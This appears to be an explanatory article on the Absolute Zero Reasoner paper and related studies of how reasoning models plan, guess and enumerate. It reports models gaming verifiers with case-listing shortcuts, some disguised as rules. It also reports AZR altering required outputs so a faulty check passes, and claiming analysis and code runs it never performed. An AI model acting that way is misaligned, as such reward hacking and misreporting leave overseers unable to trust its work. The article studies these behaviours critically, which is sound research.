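Introducing a wrong step changed only about 2.3 of roughly 10 lines and kept the same confident tone, but it removed most or all of the benefit. This is the clearest sign that the weaker models used what the comments said. Comments from another problem did serious harm, which also suggests that the models tended to follow comments even when they were irrelevant to the task. In a further test, rewording the comments, shortening them or making them sound unsure did not hurt performance, but making them vague did.

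Shuffling the comments did less damage, preserving 68% of the benefit on average across all the pairs of models. This weakens the case that the comments work as plans, since a plan depends largely on the order of its steps. Pan and colleagues conclude that the lines act mostly as separate hints. But a model might be able to put shuffled steps back in order. These comments also all came in one block before the code, whereas each comment in AZR's program comes directly before the code for its step, so the order might matter more there.

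The researchers repeated part of the experiment with Java and C# classes in real code repositories. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 had solved, its correct comments and comments from another task led to different results in 84 Java cases and 22 C# cases. The correct comments did better in 75 of the Java cases and 20 of the C# cases.

A more capable model wrote all of these comments, so they may contain ideas that the weaker model would never have produced. In this respect, the experiment is closer to AZR's proposer passing hints to its solver than to a solver making its own plan.

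To study models' own comments, Pan and colleagues changed the prompt instead. They tested 14 models with nine instructions about comments and compared the results with each model's usual performance. The table shows how many models' scores changed by a statistically significant amount under five of the instructions.

| Instruction | Better | Worse | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write no comments | 0 | 4 | 10 |
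| Write detailed comments before each major block | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Explain the reason for each choice | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Put a block of comments before all the code | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| Reason in comments throughout the code | 1 | 2 | 11 |

GPT-5.4-Nano is the best example of a model that seems to rely on its own comments. It normally solved 59.6% of the problems, compared with 46.1% without comments and 65.4% with detailed comments before each block of code. The three models whose scores fell most when comments were banned all tended to open their answers with a block of comments, so the researchers suspect that these models depend on them.

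Gemma-4-E4B's results weaken the case for this as a general rule. Its score fell the most under the ban, from 53.7% to 39.2%, but it also fell to 42.2% when the prompt asked for detailed comments. Perhaps any unusual instruction about comments lowers its score.

The instruction that banned comments also told the model to output only the final code, which might have stopped it from reasoning in ordinary text first. The last two instructions in the table had a similar restriction. GPT-OSS-120B lost about 14 points under each of these two, but gained 5 to 7 points under three other instructions that asked for comments and allowed text outside the code. The losses may therefore come from the lack of text outside the code rather than from the comments.

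Asking for an explicit plan made little difference. In one test, the researchers told two models to write numbered steps as comments before coding. In another, they had the models write a plan first and then gave it back to them. The four results ranged from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 1.9, and none was statistically significant.

Pan and colleagues conclude that a prompt can control how many comments a model writes and what they look like, but can't reliably make them correct. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that comments could help a model fix a bug, but comments generated from the faulty code gave no benefit and sometimes made the results slightly worse, because they reinforced the mistake. A model that writes a wrong plan and then follows it could reinforce its own mistake in the same way.

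Reinforcement learning might avoid this problem, because it should favour comments that lead to correct programs. Pan and colleagues also think that better comments will probably require training, not just better prompts. But useless comments can also become more common during training, so a rise in plan comments wouldn't prove that they help.

### How to test AZR's own comments

None of these experiments used a model trained like AZR, so they don't show whether its plan comments have any effect. A better test would give the same induction tasks to AZR's 14B coder model and to the Qwen model it started from. Researchers could first count how often each model writes a comment naming a step before the code for that step, excluding comments that repeat the proposer's message or the reasoning trace. If the Qwen model already did this just as often, the habit didn't emerge through AZR's training.

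Researchers could then use software to stop the models from producing the `#` character as they write, without changing the prompt. Blocking a common symbol might disturb the models for other reasons, so a control run should block something equally common that carries no meaning, such as blank lines. Researchers would then run the finished programs in Python to test them on the hidden examples.

In another run, the software could change a comment right after the model writes it. In the seven-step program, for instance, it could change step 4's comment from "multiply" to "add". If the next line of code adds the numbers, the model is following the comment. If it still multiplies them, the model is getting the step from somewhere else, and repeating the test without the message or the trace could show where.

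If AZR lost more accuracy than the original Qwen model when neither could write plan comments, that would be the strongest evidence that training had made the comments useful and not just frequent.

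## Trial and error when working back from an output to an input

Zhao and colleagues report that AZR uses trial and error on inversion tasks, where it has to find an input that makes a program produce a required output. This is less surprising than plan comments, because the task almost requires it. The researchers compare the task to "trial-and-error or online search" when they define it.

### Why inversion invites guessing

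Suppose a program multiplies a number by 3, adds 7, and outputs 52. Algebra gives the input directly. Subtracting 7 leaves 45, and dividing by 3 gives 15.

A solver that uses trial and error might start with 10, run the program and get 37, which is too small. It might then try 20 and get 67, which is too large, and then try 15 and get 52.

Algebra is quicker here, but it only works if the solver can undo every step, and many programs lose information. Suppose the program squares a number and adds up the digits of the result, and the output is 16. Infinitely many numbers have digits that add up to 16, and most of them aren't squares, so undoing the last step doesn't narrow the search much. Running the program forwards is easy, though. The inputs 10, 11, 12 and 13 give 1, 4, 9 and 16, so 13 works.

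The lost information also makes guessing easier, because several inputs can lead to the same output. In this example, 14, 22 and 23 give the same output as 13, and any of them would count as correct in AZR.

Guessing is unlikely to work on hash functions, which programmers use because they are easy to run but practically impossible to reverse. AZR's filter rejects programs that use `hashlib` or `bcrypt`, two Python modules for computing hashes.

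Many tasks lie in between, and a solver can combine the two methods. For example, AZR proposed the program with the misleading comments about "hill-climbing", which fills a matrix with numbers that depend only on the length of the input list. The required output has 16 numbers, so a list of 16 items is a natural first guess. Running the program on such a list gives 7 as the second number, but the required output has 11 there. The code adds the list's length when it calculates that number, so the difference of 4 means the list needs four more items. Any list of 20 items produces the whole output. The paper doesn't include a solver's attempt at this task.

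### What guessing costs

If guesses are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, a solver needs $1/p$ guesses on average, and the probability that $k$ guesses all fail is $(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.2$, the average is five guesses, and ten guesses all fail about 11% of the time.

The number of guesses needed rises quickly on harder tasks. With $p = 0.01$, the solver needs 100 guesses on average. AZR limits responses to 8,096 tokens, so a response can fit about 40 guesses if each takes 200 tokens. All 40 would fail about two thirds of the time.

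A solver can need far fewer guesses if it uses each failure to choose the next guess. Suppose the input is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, only one number works, and each failure shows whether the guess was too large or too small. The solver can halve the range each time, so it needs at most ten guesses. Independent random guessing would take 1,000 on average. But if the program outputs only True or False, a failure doesn't show whether the guess was too large or too small, so the solver can't halve the range.

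AZR's solver also can't run Python while it works, so it has to simulate each run in its reasoning trace. Testing a guess therefore amounts to solving a small deduction task, which the model can get wrong. A mistake can lead it to reject an input that works and waste time looking for another, or to accept an input that fails and end the search with a wrong answer.

Let $s$ be the probability that the model accepts an input that works, and $e$ the probability that it accepts one that doesn't. If it keeps making independent guesses until it accepts one, its answer is correct with probability

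$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)e}.$$

With $s = 0.9$, $e = 0.05$ and $p = 0.2$, the answer is correct about 82% of the time. If the task is harder and $p$ is only 0.02, this falls to about 27%, even though the model simulates each run equally accurately. It tries many more bad inputs for each good one, so it has more chances to accept a bad one by mistake.

Training corrects these mistakes only indirectly. If the model wrongly rejects a good input but finds another one later, the response still earns the full reward, so training can reinforce the faulty check.

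### AZR's search for a list and a target

The paper's main example of trial and error uses a program that takes a list of numbers and a target. The program calculates the running totals of the list, looks for two that differ by the target, and returns the earlier one. The model has to find a list and a target that make the program return 1.

The model starts by working backwards. It correctly concludes that two of the totals must differ by the target and that the earlier one must be 1. It could have built an input from this, but it starts guessing instead. These are the guesses in the longer of the two printed versions of the trace:

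| List | Target | Running totals | Differences (later total minus earlier) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2] | 1 | 1, 3 | 2 | No match |
| [1, 0] | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | No match |
| [2, −1, 1] | 1 | 2, 1, 2 | −1, 0, 1 | Returns 1 |

The last guess is correct. It isn't the input that the proposer had used, but the program returns 1 for both.

The steps before the last guess are less convincing. For the first two lists, the model also subtracts each total from itself, which always gives 0 and can't match a target of 1. After testing [1, 0], it refers to a matching pair in the second and third positions and a returned value of 3, but the list of totals has only two positions, and neither contains a 3. This sentence may be left over from a guess that the researchers cut, rather than a mistake by the model. The shorter version of the trace has a note that the model tried three more examples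 after the first, while the longer version shows only one before the final guess.

The model then writes that "no simple example seems to work" and moves on to a longer list. But [1, 1] with a target of 1 works. Its totals are 1 and 2, which differ by 1, so the program returns 1. The model had tried 2 and 0 as the second number, but not 1.

The model also missed an easier solution. The target is part of the input, so the model could have changed it, but it kept the target at 1 in every printed guess. Any list of two numbers that starts with 1 works if the target equals the second number. The first guess, [1, 2], would have been correct with a target of 2, and the model had already calculated that the two totals differed by 2.

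The trace still shows trial and error, since the model proposes inputs, simulates the program, rejects the inputs that fail and finds one that works. But the model shows little sign of learning from its failures. The researchers describe it as "self-correcting" on these tasks, and in this example it corrects itself mostly by trying another input.

### The Sudoku and sum-product puzzles

Zhao and colleagues also gave AZR's 14B coder model two informal tests ("vibe checks"), each a puzzle they had rewritten as an inversion task. They report that the model verified both answers, but the traces contain almost no search and very little verification.

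The first puzzle is a Sudoku. The program takes a completed grid, checks that it follows the rules, blanks out 51 of the 81 cells at random and returns what is left. To find the input, the model has to solve the puzzle.

The model describes the program and then writes out a complete grid in one go. It doesn't fill in cells step by step, try a digit and take it back, or compare the grid with any of the given digits. Its only check is to state that the grid is complete and valid. It then notes that the program picks the blank cells at random, and it writes that "we can assume" the program would produce the required output.

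That assumption is almost certainly false for any single run. There are about $1.4 \times 10^{22}$ ways to choose 51 cells out of 81, so the program would almost never blank the same cells twice. AZR's usual check, which runs the program on the solver's answer, would therefore mark even the correct grid as wrong. The program also uses random numbers, so the training filter would have rejected it. Zhao and colleagues report that the grid was correct, so they presumably compared it with the puzzle in some other way.

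In the sum-product puzzle, the solver has to find two different whole numbers greater than 1 whose sum is at most 100. The program narrows down the possible pairs in three steps:

1. It keeps a sum only if every pair with that sum has a product that another pair shares.
2. Among the pairs with those sums, it looks for products that now belong to only one pair.
3. It keeps a sum if exactly one of its pairs has such a product.

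This leaves 4 and 13 as the only pair for which the program returns True. Blind guessing would be a poor method because there are 2,352 possible pairs, and a wrong guess returns False without indicating how close it was.

Guessing is also unnecessary. The part of the program that narrows down the pairs doesn't use the solver's input, so a solver could deduce the answer by following the code from start to finish, even though the puzzle looks like an inversion task.

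The model restates the code step by step but doesn't carry out the calculation. It writes that "after detailed analysis or by running the code with different values" it has found 4 and 13. The trace contains no such analysis, and the model couldn't run code. It then checks that 4 is smaller than 13 and that their sum is no more than 100. It writes that it still needs to check the sums and the product, and that running the code or logical deduction confirms the answer.

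A real check takes more work, none of which is in the trace. The product of 4 and 13 is 52, which is also the product of 2 and 26. The second pair adds up to 28, but so do 5 and 23, the only allowed pair with a product of 115. Step 1 therefore rules out 28, which leaves 4 and 13 as the only remaining pair with a product of 52. The solver would still have to confirm that 17 passes step 1, rule out the six other pairs that add up to 17, and then rule out every other sum.

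The model may simply have remembered the answers. The sum-product game is an existing puzzle, so the pretraining text may have contained its solution along with its rules. It could also have contained the Sudoku's solution if that puzzle had been published. Researchers could test this by swapping digits throughout the Sudoku, for example turning every 1 into a 7 and every 7 into a 1. The new puzzle would be exactly as hard, but the model would be much less likely to have seen its solution. If the model then failed, or gave the original solution, memory would be the better explanation.

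The model could also have done some of the work inside the network without writing it down. Models designed to reason in internal states instead of text do this. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), one such model switched from one leading answer to another on 32% of questions. But AZR isn't designed this way, and its Sudoku and sum-product traces don't show whether it searched internally or relied on memory.

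### Response lengths and benchmark scores

During training, AZR's responses grew most on inversion tasks, although its induction responses remained longer. This growth is Zhao and colleagues' main evidence that trial and error became more common.

These findings are compatible because one is about growth in response length and the other is about total length. If inversion responses grew from 300 to 900 tokens while induction responses grew from 1,000 to 1,200 (invented figures), the inversion responses would have grown more but still be shorter.

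The researchers' explanation of the second finding is harder to follow. They say the order of the lengths fits their intuition because the model tries one input after another, but repeated guesses should make inversion responses longer, not shorter. A simpler explanation is that an induction answer has to include a whole program, while an inversion answer is often a single line. The induction prompt also suggests testing the program on each example.

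Response length is a poor measure of search. A response can grow because the model tests more inputs, but also because it spends longer analysing the program or makes pointless comparisons, such as subtracting a total from itself. A better measure would be the number of different inputs the model tests per response, on the same tasks before and after training.

CRUXEval is a public benchmark that tests whether models understand Python programs. One part of it, CRUXEval-I, requires them to predict an input from a program and its output. Zhao and colleagues used CRUXEval-I and two tests of output prediction to track AZR's progress. The plain 7B model improved steadily on these tests during training. Among the coder models, the 7B and 14B versions were still improving after 200 steps, while the 3B version seemed to level off.

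CRUXEval's questions stay the same, so these results avoid one problem with the length graphs, which is that AZR's own tasks change during training. But the scores measure only whether the answers are correct. A model could improve on CRUXEval-I by guessing more often, simulating programs more accurately or getting better at algebra. Output prediction also improved, which is a reason to take more accurate simulation seriously, since following a program correctly helps with both kinds of task.

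The model's success on its own inversion tasks is even harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues noticed that some proposed programs contained global variables (values defined outside the function) that could reveal the answer. They seem to have found this most often when the solver had to find an input. Removing the variables lowered performance on the self-play tasks, so the researchers kept them. They argue that the solver still has to reason when the answer is visible and may benefit from seeing it. But the model may have solved some of these tasks by copying the input from the program without searching for it.

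### One long search or several short ones

Even if AZR's model does search, searching may not be the best use of its tokens. A model could instead write several short responses independently, which is called parallel sampling, rather than one long response with many guesses. In a single long response, the model can backtrack, which means abandoning an attempt and trying something else from an earlier point.

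Qin and Alvarez-Melis (2025) conclude in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* that backtracking doesn't help on every task. They compared sequential search with backtracking to parallel sampling, and backtracking did better on Sudoku but worse on CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

They also identify two ways it can make a model worse. Training on fixed examples of searches can lock the model into a poor strategy, and training it to write out its reasoning can discourage reasoning it would otherwise do without words. The first problem applies less to AZR, because nobody gave it example searches to copy. The second may apply in part, because AZR's prompts and format reward encourage it to write out its reasoning, although nobody supplied that reasoning.

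For inversion tasks, a model working in one long response has to analyse the program only once and can learn from earlier guesses. With parallel sampling, Python can check each answer, so errors in the model's simulation can't lead it to settle on an input that fails.

A rough calculation illustrates these advantages. Suppose the model needs 300 tokens to analyse a program and 100 to propose and test an input that works with probability 0.2. One response with ten guesses takes up to 1,300 tokens, while three separate responses with one guess each take 1,200.

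If the model simulates runs as accurately as in the earlier example ($s = 0.9$ and $e = 0.05$), the long response gives a correct answer about 75% of the time. With three short responses and Python to check them, at least one is correct about 49% of the time. But if the analysis took almost no tokens, the model could fit 13 short responses in the same number of tokens, and at least one would be correct about 95% of the time. The better method therefore depends on how much work the guesses can share and how reliably the model can test them.

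The calculation assumes that the model learns nothing from its failures. If it does learn from them, the long response has a further advantage. This may partly explain why backtracking helped on Sudoku, where a contradiction rules out a digit and narrows the choices for other cells. In the AZR trace with the running totals, the model did not use most of the information it could have drawn from its failed guesses.

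Zhao and colleagues don't compare AZR's long responses with parallel sampling on inversion tasks. The comparison would be fairly easy, because Python can check any number of answers. Researchers could give the original Qwen model and the trained AZR model the same number of tokens per task, with Qwen writing many short answers and AZR writing one long one. They would also need to run AZR with short answers, since training may have improved its first guess as well as its search.

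## Enumeration when inferring a program from examples

Zhao and colleagues also list enumeration among the behaviours that emerged in AZR. It matters most on induction tasks, where the solver must write a program from examples. "Enumeration" can mean three different things on such a task.

Suppose the examples map 2 to 4 and 3 to 9. A solver could use program search, trying candidate programs such as "add 2", "double" and "square" until one fits both examples. If it already suspects "square", it could use example checking, testing that program on each example. It could also use case listing, writing a program that returns 4 for 2 and 9 for 3, which fits both examples without containing a general rule.

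A report that a model "enumerates" could therefore be evidence of careful reasoning or of the opposite.

### Program search

Software that writes programs from examples is older than language models. Millions of people have used it through FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel that works out how to reformat text from a few examples. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, describe the simplest method as guess-and-check enumeration, which means running candidate programs one after another until one fits the examples.

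A tiny programming language might have four operations on lists: sort, reverse, double every number, and drop the first number. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible programs of three operations, and a computer can easily run all of them on the example [3, 1, 2] → [4, 6]. Three of them turn the first list into the second. All three sort the list before dropping the first number. They differ only in when they double the numbers, which doesn't change the output for any list.

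With a less helpful example, the search could not determine the rule. If the input were [1, 2, 3] and the output still [4, 6], six programs would fit. Three of these drop the first number before sorting, so they would turn [3, 1, 2] into [2, 4], while the other three would turn it into [4, 6].

The bigger problem is that, with four operations to choose from, each extra step multiplies the number of candidates by four, so there are 1,048,576 sequences of ten operations. With 20 operations to choose from, there are 8,000 sequences of three and about 10 trillion sequences of ten. To avoid this, FlashFill's designers restricted it to a small language for editing text, which makes the search fast but rules out most programs.

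AZR writes Python, which has no such restriction. If writing and testing a candidate took 100 tokens, AZR's limit of 8,096 tokens would allow about 80 candidates, barely more than the number of programs of length three in the toy language. So AZR can't search Python exhaustively in its reasoning trace, and any search it does has to start from good guesses.

Li and Ellis fine-tuned DeepSeekCoder, a model pretrained on code, to write programs from examples alone. It almost never found a correct program on the first try and needed tens or hundreds of samples. Software ran each sample on the examples and discarded those that failed. Even a few thousand samples would cover only a tiny fraction of the possible programs, so the model's guesses must have been good.

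They also tested whether the model was guessing blindly, meaning that it ignored the examples and wrote programs typical of its training data. If it were, the problems that needed the most samples would be those whose solutions were rare in the training data. Instead, the number of samples depended more closely on the probability the model gave the solution after seeing the examples. Some of this link is automatic, since a program with a probability of 1 in 100 takes about 100 samples to find. But a model that ignored the examples would give the solution the same probability with or without them, so the difference is still good evidence against blind guessing.

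The model did better on problems like those in its training data. A 7-billion-parameter version solved 76% of a set of text-editing problems when its training data came from the same collection, but 59% when the data came from an easier collection. Li and Ellis had also trained the model on examples paired with finished programs, so it didn't develop this strategy without being taught.

### What AZR enumerates

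On induction tasks, Zhao and colleagues write that the model "systematically checks each test case" to confirm that its program works, as the prompt recommends. They don't describe a search through candidate programs. The paper prints only one reasoning trace from a solver on an induction task, with parts cut, and the model considers a single program in it.

The most complete enumeration in the paper is on a deduction task. The program looks for pairs of numbers in the list [2, 3, 5, 7, 10] whose product is 10. The model writes out all ten pairs and correctly finds that only 2 and 5 fit. However, the program goes through the pairs in the same order with two nested loops. Following those steps takes care, but it doesn't show that the model would choose to enumerate on its own.

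### A check that changed nothing

In the one printed induction trace, the message contains the whole rule, which is to sort the list, multiply the element at index $i$ by $n-i$, where $n$ is the length of the list, and add up the results. The solver therefore has little to infer and mainly has to turn the rule into Python and test the program on five examples.

Python counts positions from 0, so the multipliers for a list of four numbers are 4, 3, 2 and 1. For [1, 2, 3, 4], the sum is 4 + 6 + 6 + 4 = 20, which matches the example.

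The model starts by counting from 1 instead. This gives the multipliers 3, 2, 1 and 0, the products 3, 4, 3 and 0, and a sum of 10. The example requires 20, which should point to a mistake in the calculation, but the model suggests that the examples may contain an error. It then writes a program that counts from 0, as Python programs normally do. The program is correct, although the model never identifies its earlier mistake.

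Next, it checks the program on [1, 2, 3, 4]. It lists the multipliers as 3, 4, 3 and 0, but these are the products from its failed calculation. Multiplying each element by its number and adding the results gives 3 + 8 + 9 + 0 = 20, which is the right total only by coincidence.

The table compares the outputs the model gives in its check with those its program really returns.

| Input | Required output | The program's real output | Output in the model's check |
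|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| [4, 3, 2, 1] | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| [3, 1, 4, 2] | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| [1, 2, 2, 3] | 17 | 17 | 13 |
| [5] | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The model labels its own figures "corrected outputs" and writes that the program matches them. Counting from 1 gives the 0 for [5]. The 13 is harder to explain, because counting from 1 gives 9 and the reused products give 17, which would have been right by a second coincidence. The missing parts of the trace may explain it.

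The model goes through the cases one by one, but when two of its five results contradict the examples, it changes the required outputs and accepts the program. According to the paper's caption, the model confirms that all the cases pass. A check constrains an answer only if a mismatch makes the model revise the program or redo the calculation.

Such a check doesn't help if a model accepts wrong answers as often as right ones. In the formula for trial and error in the previous section, $s$ and $e$ are then equal, so the probability that an accepted answer is correct is $p$, the same as without a check.

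Ignoring the result also happened to help in this case, because the program was correct and the check was wrong. A model that acted on the check might have replaced the correct program with a faulty one. A response like this one still earns the full reward in training, so the update can reinforce a faulty check, as it can with trial and error.

In a proposal printed in the paper for another induction task, the model works out the outputs for ten inputs, and all ten match those Python later computed. The arithmetic is easier there, because the program only replaces numbers using a short table and adds them up. Still, a faulty check in one trace doesn't mean AZR's checks are usually faulty, and the paper doesn't count how often they catch a mistake.

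### Why half the examples are hidden

The same proposal shows why the solver doesn't get to see all the examples. The program replaces 0 with 2, 1 with 3, 2 with 1 and 3 with 0, leaves 4 unchanged, and adds up the results. The message gives nothing away, since it only asks the solver to find the rule. These are the first five examples, which the solver would see:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| [0] | 2 |
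| [1, 2, 3] | 4 |
| [4, 1] | 7 |
| [2, 1, 0] | 6 |
| [3, 0, 2, 4] | 7 |

If the solver suspects that each number has a fixed replacement, it can work out the whole table. The first example shows that 0 becomes 2. It then follows from the fourth example that the replacements for 1 and 2 add up to 4, and from the second that 3 becomes 0. The two remaining examples determine the rest.

A case-listing program is much easier to write. It needs five `if` statements, one for each visible input, each returning the output from the table. It passes every visible example, so even careful checking against those examples can't expose it.

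The hidden examples can expose a program that only lists the cases it was shown. One of them is [1, 1, 1], which should give 9, and the list has no entry for it. AZR rewards a program only if it gets all ten examples right, so this one would earn −0.5. Without hidden examples, it would earn the same full reward as the real rule. Zhao and colleagues say they hold examples back to discourage solutions made of "if-else logic".

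Hidden examples are less effective at catching enumeration when a program has few possible outputs. Suppose the program returns only True or False, and the solver writes one that lists the visible cases and returns True for everything else. The solver's program passes five hidden examples about 3% of the time if True and False are equally common, and about 33% of the time if 80% of outputs are True. Examples can also be redundant. In the sorting task, three of the five visible inputs contain the same four numbers in a different order, so together they give the solver no more information than one would.

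Zhao and colleagues scored how hard the solver's programs and the originals were to follow, and the solver's were slightly simpler, by 0.27 on average. Long chains of `if` statements, one way to list cases, would tend to raise this score, so the solver probably didn't use them often. This is weak evidence against case listing, though, because a case list written as a lookup table can score as very simple.

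### Models that list cases because it pays

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a reward does accept lists of cases, using puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, with details such as colour, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car".

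A simple checking program applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the resulting labels with the correct ones. It therefore also accepts an answer that just lists the eastbound trains, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound."

To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues gave every train and car a new name and left everything else unchanged. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed with the original names and failed with the new ones. Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles once, 250 at each of four difficulty levels.

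| Model | Outcome-only reinforcement learning? | Hardest puzzles solved with a real rule | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Presumed | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Presumed | 44% | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | Presumed | 23% | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | Presumed | 8% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | Presumed | 3% | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Yes | 2% | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | Yes | 2% | 0 |
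| OLMo-3 7B | Yes | 0% | 0 |
| Ministral-3 14B | No | 7% | 0 |
| GPT-4o | Presumed not | 1% | 0 |

GPT-5 nano is the extreme case, finding a real rule 3% of the time on the hardest puzzles and using a shortcut on 184 of 250. On the easiest of the four levels, no model took more than two shortcuts, and over 90% of all shortcuts came on the two hardest levels. This suggests that models fall back on shortcuts when they can't find a rule. At higher reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini solved more puzzles properly but also took more shortcuts.

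Some of the lists were disguised as rules. One answer from GPT-5 had the form of a general rule, but its condition was that the train contains one of several cars identified by name. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may push models to conceal what they are doing. A simpler possibility is that the model was following the required format, since the task asks for a rule and this is the easiest way to make a list look like one.

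Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with outcome-only reinforcement learning. The models without this training took no shortcuts, but two of the three OLMo models with it also took none. The third, OLMo-3.1, had more of this training than OLMo-3 and took 13. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. The comparison is consistent with the idea that this training can lead to case listing, but it can't show that the training was the cause.

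Their training experiment is much stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, which already had some training in reasoning, on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. The only difference was that one copy was rewarded for rules that worked with the original names and the other for rules that worked after the renaming.

In the copy rewarded on puzzles with their original names, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The score with the original names then kept climbing, while the score after renaming levelled off. By the end, they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the copy rewarded on the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero. Nobody demonstrated case listing to the first copy, which developed this strategy because the reward allowed it. The evidence comes from only one small model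 and one kind of puzzle.

Renaming and hidden examples catch different mistakes. A rule such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car or a short blue car" could fit the visible trains by accident. Renaming would not reveal the mistake, because colours and lengths stay the same, but testing the rule on new trains could. AZR's hidden examples therefore protect against a wider range of mistakes, as long as they are varied enough.

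### Do models look for rules or match similar examples?

Case listing is an extreme way of doing without a rule. A model could also predict a new case by comparing it to the most similar example it has seen, and several researchers have tried to find out which of these methods models use.

Early experiments suggested that models were better at proposing rules than at testing them. *Hypothesis Search* (Wang, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 on 100 puzzles from ARC. In each puzzle, the solver sees pairs of coloured grids and has to work out how one becomes the other. GPT-4 wrote 64 possible rules in words, condensed them to eight, and wrote eight programs for each. Software ran the programs on the examples, and GPT-4 had up to three rounds to fix those that failed.

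| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 predicts the new grid directly | 17% |
| GPT-4 writes 64 programs without stating rules first | 23% |
| GPT-4 states rules, then writes programs | 30% |
| A person picks a correct rule from GPT-4's 64 | 33% |
| A person writes the rule | 45% |

This is program search, in which a language model proposes candidate programs and Python tests them. Both parts contributed. When GPT-4 had to apply a rule itself instead of writing a program, it solved only 19% of the puzzles, even when a person had written the rule. Human annotators judged that it had proposed a correct rule for 49 of the 100 puzzles, so it often had a correct rule but no working program for it.

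*Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) came to a similar conclusion, describing language models as "phenomenal hypothesis proposers" that do well when separate software filters their proposals. AZR's solver has to test its proposals in its own reasoning trace, and the sorting example shows that this testing can fail badly.

The clearest evidence that models match similar examples comes from *MIRAGE* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which tested models on made-up rules for changing short lists of numbers. One rule turns [A, B, C] into [B + C, B + C, C], so [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7]. After seeing five examples, a model had to either state the rule or predict the output for a new list. With lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated the correct rule 41% of the time and predicted the correct output 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5, the figures were 44% and 79%.

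Predicting an output might be easier than inferring the rule. To test this, Li and colleagues changed one of three examples so that it broke the rule. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about three quarters on both tasks, which suggests that it wasn't getting outputs right by guessing. The control is less convincing for Claude 3.5, whose accuracy fell by 81% for rules but only 66% for predictions.

They then varied how close the examples were to the new list. With lists of five numbers, GPT-4o predicted 84% of outputs correctly when every number in the examples was within 1 of the corresponding number in the new list. Its accuracy was 49% when every number was further away, and 66% with random examples. A model that had found the rule wouldn't need nearby examples to apply it.

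After solving one list, GPT-4o was right more than 90% of the time on very similar lists, but in one setting it was right only about half the time across all possible lists. It seems to match nearby examples rather than apply a general rule. *An Incomplete Loop* (2024) also compared the rules that models stated with their success at answering from examples. It found a small positive link on vocabulary tasks but not in its other domains.

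These results are from models that are now old and didn't have AZR's kind of training, but they show why induction tasks are demanding. A solver that has to write a program can't just match similar examples, because its program has to work on inputs it hasn't seen.

Later studies differ on whether long reasoning helps. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested eight models on four games with both ordinary and hidden special rules. Most models did well on the ordinary rules, but models designed to reason at length did consistently worse than the others on the special rules. The paper attributes this to reasoning steps that tend to refine the current guess instead of discarding it, so a bad early guess can persist.

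*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) found an advantage for most reasoning models in a game where the player can choose what to test. The game is based on a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, who told people that 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and let them test other triples. Many guessed "even numbers increasing by two" and tested triples that fit their guess, such as 8, 10, 12. The answer was always yes, because the real rule was any increasing sequence. Only a triple that broke their own rule, such as 1, 2, 3, could have shown them that it was too narrow.

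In the version for language models, the player sees three words from a hidden category. For example, the words might name three vertebrates when the category is all animals. The player has up to 20 turns to test other words or guess the category. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, won 75% of 100 games, while the best model without extended reasoning won 41%. But two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, won only 12% and 21%, less than any model without extended reasoning.

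Across the 12 models, those that more often tested words fitting their own current guess won less often, with a correlation of −0.78. Such words made up only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66–82% for the models without extended reasoning. Each model also refereed its own games, so bad feedback could have caused some failures, but Bertolazzi and colleagues found that referee errors made little difference. They designed the games so that the first guess would usually be too narrow, which is when testing words that don't fit the guess is most useful. When a guess is too broad, testing words that fit it can expose the mistake.

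AZR's solver can't run tests of this kind, because it can't get the output for a new input. It could still look for a second program that fits the visible examples but gives different outputs on other inputs, as with the two sets of list programs that both turn [1, 2, 3] into [4, 6]. Finding one would show that the examples don't determine the rule. In the printed trace, the model never looks for one.

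## How researchers identify strategies in written reasoning

Zhao and colleagues support their claims about AZR's strategies with a few printed transcripts and graphs of response length. Other researchers have counted words, used a second language model to label the traces, or mapped how the steps of a trace connect. These methods can give different results for the same text, so whether a strategy seems to have emerged depends partly on how researchers look for it.

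### Reading selected transcripts

The simplest method is to read some traces, choose a few and describe what the model does in them. This is a good way to discover behaviours that nobody thought to look for, but a chosen trace shows only that the behaviour happened at least once. An AZR run produces about 192,000 responses, so even a behaviour found in one response in 1,000 would give researchers about 190 examples to choose from.

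A single transcript can't show that training changed anything. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) prints answers to the same problem from before and after training. In one pair, the trained version of Mistral-Small-24B substitutes its solution into the original expression, finds that it breaks a condition, and writes "let's try another possibility". The base model doesn't make this check. The pair is better evidence than a single transcript, although the researchers chose which pair to print.

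### Counting words and phrases

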